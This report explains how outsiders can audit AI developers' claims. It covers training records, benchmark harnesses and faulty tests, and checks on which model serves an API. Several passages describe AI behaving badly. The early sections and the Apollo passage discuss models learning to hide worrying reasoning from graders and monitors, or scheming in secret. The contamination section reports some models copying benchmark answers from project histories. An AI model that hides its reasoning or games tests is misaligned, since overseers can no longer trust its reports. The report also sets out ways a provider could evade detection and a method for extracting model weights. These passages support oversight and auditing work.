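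AI developers have not always kept a model's reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. OpenAI discovered that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. It asked Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for comments, and Redwood discusses the discovery in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

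No amount of questioning the finished model can settle whether the grader saw the model's reasoning during training. If the grader received the reasoning but ignored it, every score would be the same as without the reasoning. Training would then make the same adjustments to the weights and, with the same seed and identical hardware, produce the same model. The claim that the grader never saw the reasoning would be false, but inspecting the weights could not expose it, and neither could asking the model, which has no record of what the grader received.

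Even when the grader does react to the reasoning, the evidence may be too rare to find. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses points only in those. Since 1.5% of all attempts are affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it. An auditor who then found no mention of the wish could not tell whether the model had never had it or had learned not to mention it.

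The code that prepares the grader's input would answer the question much more directly, because a reader could check whether it removes the reasoning before passing the attempt to the grader. But a training run may use hundreds of tasks with different graders, and a single setting could switch the removal off for one of them. The developer may also have changed the code since the run. The auditor therefore needs a dated log of which version of the code ran with which settings, as well as a sample of the text each grader received. OpenAI had its own code but found the mistake only when it built a system to scan past training runs for it.

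OpenAI also checked whether the mistake had done any harm. It found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused, but it still put the chance that the models had learned to hide something worrying at perhaps 3%. The risk depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning the models received, which OpenAI's staff knew but the company treats as a trade secret. Redwood Research says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

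Even if there were proof that the graders never saw a model's reasoning, that reasoning might still be untrustworthy. Redwood Research points out that rewarding only a model's answers can also change how it reasons, and that a new model can pick up an older model's misleading habits by training on its output.

OpenAI has since proposed stricter records. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines require tamper-proof records of what models do in reinforcement learning, and enough access for auditors to check the safety argument, according to the journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Tamper-proof storage prevents a developer from altering a record later, but the developer could still leave something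 out at the start, so an auditor also needs a way to connect the record to the finished weights.

### Tying a record to the weights

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, an early scheme for verifying training. The developer hands over a series of encrypted checkpoints, a list of the data used between them and other information such as the state of the optimiser. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. Checking every step this way would take as much computation as the original training.

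Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper checks that would also catch a developer who lies about the data. Their developer has to disclose the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints up to the final weights. The auditor then checks this record in three ways:

1. The auditor confirms that the developer took the random seed from the data itself. The rule is s = H(H(d₁) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r), where H is a hash function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins the fingerprints together, and r is a number the developer chooses. Changing a single document changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of all the data. This makes it very hard to find a cleaner dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
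2. The auditor checks that each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly came just before it. A network predicts text better shortly after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as the average error on text kept out of training minus the error on the document in question, and the difference should jump at the right checkpoint.
3. The auditor retrains a few suspicious stretches. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the new weights only have to come close to the recorded ones.

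The seed and memory checks take about 1.3% of the original training compute when the auditor samples 1% of the data. Retraining takes additional compute and requires suitable hardware.

Choi and colleagues tried the checks mainly on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which they trained on the Brown students' dataset. The checks exposed a record stitched together from two different runs and another with invented intermediate checkpoints. When the researchers secretly added data to one stretch of training, the memory check missed it because an auditor can't test for undisclosed documents. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and retraining on the declared data did not reproduce them. Smaller additions could still escape detection, including the few documents needed to plant a backdoor.

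The method has no mathematical guarantee, and Choi and colleagues presented it as an initial proposal. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix the data and their order in advance. An auditor who wanted to know what the graders saw could still compare logs with checkpoints, but would lack the method's protection against a substituted record.

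### Letting outsiders inspect the run

A developer could let outsiders examine the training run without waiting for a complete proof. Apollo Research argues for this in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026). Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A model that schemes well and whose reasoning nobody can interpret would pass a test of its final checkpoint, but a checkpoint from before it learned to hide might still reveal the scheming. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and notes that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge on its own.

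Apollo Research propose three kinds of assessment, which require increasingly different things from the developer:

| Assessment | What the outsider examines | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Answers and reasoning from intermediate checkpoints | A bad tendency that appeared and then vanished from view |
| Data inspection | Example answers, training tasks, graders and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and where it came from |
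| Process review | A log of problems the developer noticed and what it did about them | Repeated fixes that may have hidden a problem |

The process review covers influences on the model's reasoning that the grader code alone would not show. For example, a developer might see alarming reasoning in a checkpoint and train the model on a set of better-looking examples. No grader had access to the reasoning, but if the developer does this often enough, the effect may be much the same as if one had.

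Developers' main objection is confidentiality, since training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. Evaluators could inspect bulk data on the developer's own machines, with strict limits on how much they can take out. Apollo relies on non-disclosure agreements to protect ideas, but concedes that an evaluator can't unlearn a secret. It suggests starting with old training runs or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints. Evaluators could also send the developer instructions for an automated search and receive only the scores, though they would probably need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

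These answers deal better with data than with ideas. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets. This shows that such arrangements can work, but they work partly because a leak would have serious legal and commercial consequences. Apollo also hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its suggestion to begin with checkpoint evaluations is still sensible. The developer can run an outsider's tests on its own machines during training, without handing over any training data or delaying a release. But the outsider then has to trust the developer to use the right checkpoints and return all the results.

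By November 2026, OpenAI had adopted part of this approach for its internal reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Outsiders can check that evidence only with access to the checkpoints and records behind it.

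## Test code: one model under two harnesses, and tests found faulty

Outsiders can get test code much more easily than training records. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The organisations that run the best-known benchmarks publish the tasks, the harness or both, so outsiders can ask whether a score measures what the developer claims. In 2026, such questions arose about a set of puzzle games on which one model got two very different scores, and about two programming benchmarks with many faulty tests.

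### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

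OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The same day, the ARC Prize foundation published scores for it under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A language model retains nothing between requests, so during a long game it has only what the harness passes to it. The Standard harness passes on notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older part, which is known as compaction.

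ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
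| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored far higher under the Provider Adapter than it did at any setting under the Standard harness. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so a reader cannot tell whether this difference is due to chance.

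ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison between models because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Using the same interface for every model can put some at a disadvantage. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and the company's products preserve that reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to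 38.3%.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that results are harder to compare when developers use different settings, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. His distinction matters because a custom harness can contain much of the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

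### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it had practically reached the maximum score. A table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness with two changed settings, but did not mention that the other models had used the Standard one.

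The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison with Sol and later corrected it. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the matching figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. The apparent gain of 92.1 points can be split accordingly:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

Under the same harness, the newer model scores 54.9 points higher, and changing the harness adds another 37.2. Astra's improvement is very large with or without the change of harness. But someone who knows only that "Astra scored 99.9%" cannot check the figure, because the same model scored 62.7% under the other harness. OpenAI's July result for Sol can't be compared with Astra's score under the Provider Adapter, because it comes from the public games, which are harder than the hidden games used for Astra's scores. TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare the era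 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), while ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

The better harness for an audit depends on the claim being tested. The Standard harness is reasonable for comparing two models. If a developer claims that its model cannot do something dangerous, the auditor should use the strongest harness available, as a capable attacker would. An auditor who tested Astra only under the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it.

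ARC Prize has published the code for both harnesses. A reader can confirm from the code that the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and passes it back to OpenAI, but cannot tell what that reasoning contains. ARC Prize cannot read it either.

### Programming tests that reject correct programs

Tasks can be faulty even when the harness settings are sound. The SWE-bench benchmark gives a model a bug report or change request from a real software project, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a fix, and the harness runs tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the model's fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

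In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the task description. One test file, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", so a program that did the same job with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. Another 5.1% had other faults.

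The effect on the overall score is easy to estimate:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 faulty tasks, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%.

Faulty tests alone could therefore lower a model's score by about 16 points. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. That left very little room to tell the leading models apart, which supports OpenAI's decision to stop using the benchmark.

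The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed, and these are more likely to have unfair tests. This selection also made the audit unlikely to catch tests that are too easy, because a model passes those.

### The replacement had the same trouble

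OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The next day, an outsider checked 100 randomly chosen tasks from it and published the full results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because a programmer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction. A commenter who audited the entire benchmark found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

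OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks (roughly 220) were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

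By then, the best model was passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score, and broken ones must account for at least 10. Lenient tests probably explain many of the passes on broken tasks. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution. Faulty tests can therefore go unnoticed whether scores are high or low.

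The 30% is OpenAI's own estimate, and nobody outside the company has checked it task by task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones others use. The true share could be higher, because the closer review left out the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged. The outsiders' audits make the general finding credible but don't confirm the exact figure.

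### The cost of publishing tests

Outsiders could find these faults because the tests were public, but public tests also end up in training data. A model trained on the answers may do well by reproducing them, a problem called contamination. OpenAI checked for it by using GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

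GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but no count for each model. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score, while the faulty tests lowered it.

Anyone with the published tasks and black-box access can try the same kind of questioning. If a model reproduces a solution, that is good evidence that the solution was in its training data. Failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model may benefit from text that it can't reproduce.

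Scale AI tried to prevent contamination in SWE-Bench Pro by taking the public tasks from code under licences that might deter companies from training on it, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. But a model can also find a solution during the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models were copying answers from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

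Keeping tasks secret does not fully solve the problem either. ARC Prize gave some of its older puzzles, which store colours as numbers, to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. A developer could also train a model on millions of similar generated puzzles, which would raise its score on secret puzzles it had never seen.

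### Hidden tasks and outside testers

Test designers have several ways to limit contamination, but each leaves outsiders with less to check or someone else to trust.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and code published | Faults in the tasks and scoring; the score, if the model is available | That the model did not learn the answers in training |
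| Private test run by the developer | Almost nothing | The tasks, the scoring and the result |
| Code published, tasks hidden | How the harness works; scores on sample tasks | The quality of the hidden tasks and the official score |
| Test run by a third party | Whether the developer's score agrees with an independent one | The third party, and that it received the right model |

Private tests run by the developer give outsiders the least to check. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them, so outsiders would not know if this benchmark had as many faulty tests as SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from internal tests, to come with an audit trail that covers known faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers.

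Publishing only some of a benchmark's tasks can work better. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set built from 18 start-ups' private code repositories. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks to judge the method. A model that does much worse on the commercial set may have memorised public tasks, but the commercial tasks may also be harder, and outsiders can't inspect them to find out.

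ARC Prize combines published code with hidden tasks and runs the official tests itself. It can't test a withheld model without sending the tasks to the developer's servers, so it calls this set "semi-private", and its testing policy requires developers to agree not to retain the data. Outsiders have to trust that developers comply. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no influence over testing. An academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result. Because the policy is published, readers can notice departures from it. For example, the policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

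A third party can also repeat a developer's test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own programming agent. Reproducing the figures is much better evidence of honest reporting than the published code alone. But a rerun repeats any faults in the tests, so an auditor still needs to inspect the tasks.

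### Which run produced the score?

Outsiders can use published test code to check whether a benchmark measures what the developer claims, but not whether the developer ran the code as published or used the model it names. Scores can also change when the code does not. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found five altered figures. One cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, based on a reasoning level that customers could not buy. An early draft also gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. The final figure of 99.9% matches the run at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort level.

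OpenAI also says that it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that their output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. In 2025, critics made a more serious accusation against Meta, saying it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version rather than the one it released. The benchmark's code would be the same whichever version was run. To settle such a dispute, an auditor needs records that link the run to particular weights, or a rerun through an interface shown to serve the named model. If the developer offers no interface, outsiders can judge the test but have to trust the developer's score.

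## Checking which model answers behind an interface

An interface can show a model's name while running a different version of that model. This happened in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta released to the public. Willison's *llama 4* quotes Meta's launch announcement, which credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena calculates its ratings from the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

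Users soon noticed that the model they could download didn't write the lively, emoji-filled answers seen on LMArena. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

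LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. LMArena could run this test because Meta had published the weights; otherwise it could have tested only the versions Meta chose to connect.

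### What can change behind a name

A black-box audit describes the system as it was when the auditor queried it. The provider may later replace the weights, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question) or adjust the filters. It may also quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

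Some changes happen without the provider intending them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before they were detected, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who tested either model shortly before such an incident would have described a different system from the one people used during it.

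A customer usually sees only the answer and any labels the provider attaches. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names in these interfaces as claims rather than cryptographic proofs. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the provider can use the system prompt to tell it to give a different one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference model and to the interface, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Comparing single answers can't settle this, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random.

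The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "cold and wet" and "cold and dry" have a similarity of 2. Let P be the distribution of the reference model's answers and Q that of the interface's. The distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

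MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 · (average similarity between P and Q).

If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero.

Suppose the auditor asks one question four times on each side and gets one-word answers:

- Reference: yes, yes, yes, no
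- Interface: yes, no, no, no

Each set contains six pairs of answers, of which three match, so the average similarity within each set is 0.5. There are 16 pairs with one answer from each set, and six of them match. The distance is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · (6/16) = 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is unusually large. The auditor pools all eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the source of an answer makes no difference, every division is equally likely. In this example, 34 of the 70 divisions give a distance of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. Chance would produce a gap this large about half the time, even though the two sets look quite different. If the reference had answered "yes" four times and the interface "no" four times, the distance would be 2. Only two divisions reach that, so the p-value would be about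 0.03.

Real tests use more answers, and the auditor shuffles them at random many times instead of trying every division. Gao and colleagues tried the method on five open models, using the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from the original models and from copies that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-written). With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test's median power, the share of real differences it detected, was 77.4%.

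Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model, and the 31 covered nine companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both of two common levels of precision. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The test's false alarm rate was 1% per endpoint, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected across the audit. No single test cost more than a dollar. Liang disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

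A flag shows that the answers differ, not that the provider cheated or that the answers are worse. But some differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

### What these tests miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used open models to test some of the ways a provider could avoid detection. Classifier programs can tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores, lowering Llama 3 70B's score on a general knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%.

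Model equality testing also did much worse here than in the original study. On smaller models, its power to detect compression stayed below 20%. It worked better on larger models, but if the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed copy, the test reported a difference no more often than it would have by chance. A provider could also recognise an auditor's questions and answer just those with the genuine model.

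*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalysed the answers that Gao and colleagues had published and found a similar effect of size. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen altered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one; guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier detected 8-bit compression of Llama 3 70B with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.45 on the 8B version. If compression is generally easier to detect in large models, that would help auditors of leading models, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence for such a pattern.

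An auditor who has the weights can do better by replaying the provider's answers on a trusted copy, as *DiFR* (2025) does. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 when the copy uses the same random seed as the provider. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a withheld model because they don't have its weights.

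### Withheld models and their resellers

Outsiders can still check resellers of a withheld model against the developer's own interface. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying where they get it, often to customers in countries the developers don't serve. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

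Researchers tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three services. A fingerprinting program sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and looked for the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model, and another three were unusually far from the official version. At two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

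Even a correct match did not guarantee the same behaviour. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. A researcher using a reseller would also have underestimated the safety risk, because one way of disguising harmful requests produced a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's interface and about 0.67 through the resellers.

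Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates by setting up six endpoints of their own, half of which secretly served another model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These figures cover only three kinds of substitution, all complete replacements, and results from Cai and colleagues suggest that subtler changes would be harder to catch.

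An auditor can check a reseller against the developer's official interface, but can't use that interface to check the developer. If a company has one version of its model assessed and serves customers another, every faithful reseller will pass on the unassessed version and match the official interface perfectly. *From Models to Services* (2026) states that statistical tests need reference weights to verify a model's identity, and that for a closed model they can only compare the interface's current answers with its past ones.

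| Source of the reference answers | What a difference shows | What remains unknown if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The interface does not run the published model as released | Whether there are rare or subtle changes |
| The developer's interface | A reseller serves something else | Whether the developer serves the assessed model |
| The same interface on an earlier date | Something changed between the dates | Whether it served the assessed model on either date |
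| Answers saved during the assessment | Customers get something other than the assessed system | Whether there are rare or subtle changes |

The closest available check would be to compare the public model's answers with answers saved during an assessment, which wouldn't require access to the weights. An evaluator with early access could record several hundred answers to ordinary prompts, along with the settings, and repeat the prompts through the public interface after release. The evaluator should keep the prompts secret so that the developer can't prepare answers to them. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the weights had changed, because a new system prompt could also cause one. People outside the assessment would have to rely on the evaluator, or on samples from the developer like those OpenAI published for GPT-2.

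### Watching for changes

Without such a record, outsiders can watch the interface for changes. Repeating a full model equality test every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs about 14 cents. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages over many requests using a permutation test.

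This method achieved an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered copies of five open models, while model equality testing achieved 0.670. The method could detect a single step of further training. Training usually changes weights throughout the network, so even the reply to "x" shifts a little.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers knows how many changes took place, so the researchers reported only large and abrupt shifts. When they asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer.

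Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. Even if the method would have caught every change, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (3/6.9, by the rule of three).

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the answers. They look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts rounding and other small disturbances decide which of the two appears. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so that only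 one of them still appears.

The method checks five such prompts three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model will give three identical replies to one prompt a quarter of the time, but to each of the five in only about one check in a thousand, since (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001. Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

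These methods can't identify the cause of a change, which could be new weights, new chips or an edited system prompt. They can also miss changes that matter to a safety audit. For example, a provider could remove a filter that blocks questions about weapons without affecting the reply to "x". A detected change is a good reason to repeat an audit, but the old audit may no longer apply even if these methods detect no change.

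### What output probabilities give away

Output probabilities also reveal something about how a model is built. For each prompt p, a language model computes a list of h numbers, written g(p), where h is called the hidden width. It then multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

A language model computes its probabilities from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's hidden width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. They therefore computed 32,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers, so the scores couldn't all vary independently.

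A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. Suppose W turns the hidden numbers (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, a − b). Three prompts might give:

| Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The last row of scores is twice the first plus three times the second. However many prompts we add, two rows are enough to build all the others. The number of rows needed is the rank of the table, and here it equals the hidden width.

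The same holds for any model of this form. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden numbers for n prompts, the matrix of all the scores is

Q = W · H, and therefore rank(Q) ≤ h.

With enough varied prompts, the rank normally reaches h. Log probabilities give almost the same result, because they equal the scores minus one constant per prompt, and subtracting those constants can raise the rank by at most 1. Computers round the scores, so in practice one looks for the point where the remaining independent variation drops sharply to the level of rounding error.

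Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models and found the width to within 1 for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then applied the method to withheld models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and for less than $20 they recovered the whole of W for both, up to a linear transformation. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

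An auditor could use a model's width to test some claims about its identity. Two models with different widths can't have the same weights, so the auditor could detect an unannounced switch to a narrower model. Equal widths are much weaker evidence that two models are the same, because further training doesn't normally change the width. For example, a developer could remove all of a model's safety training and leave its width unchanged.

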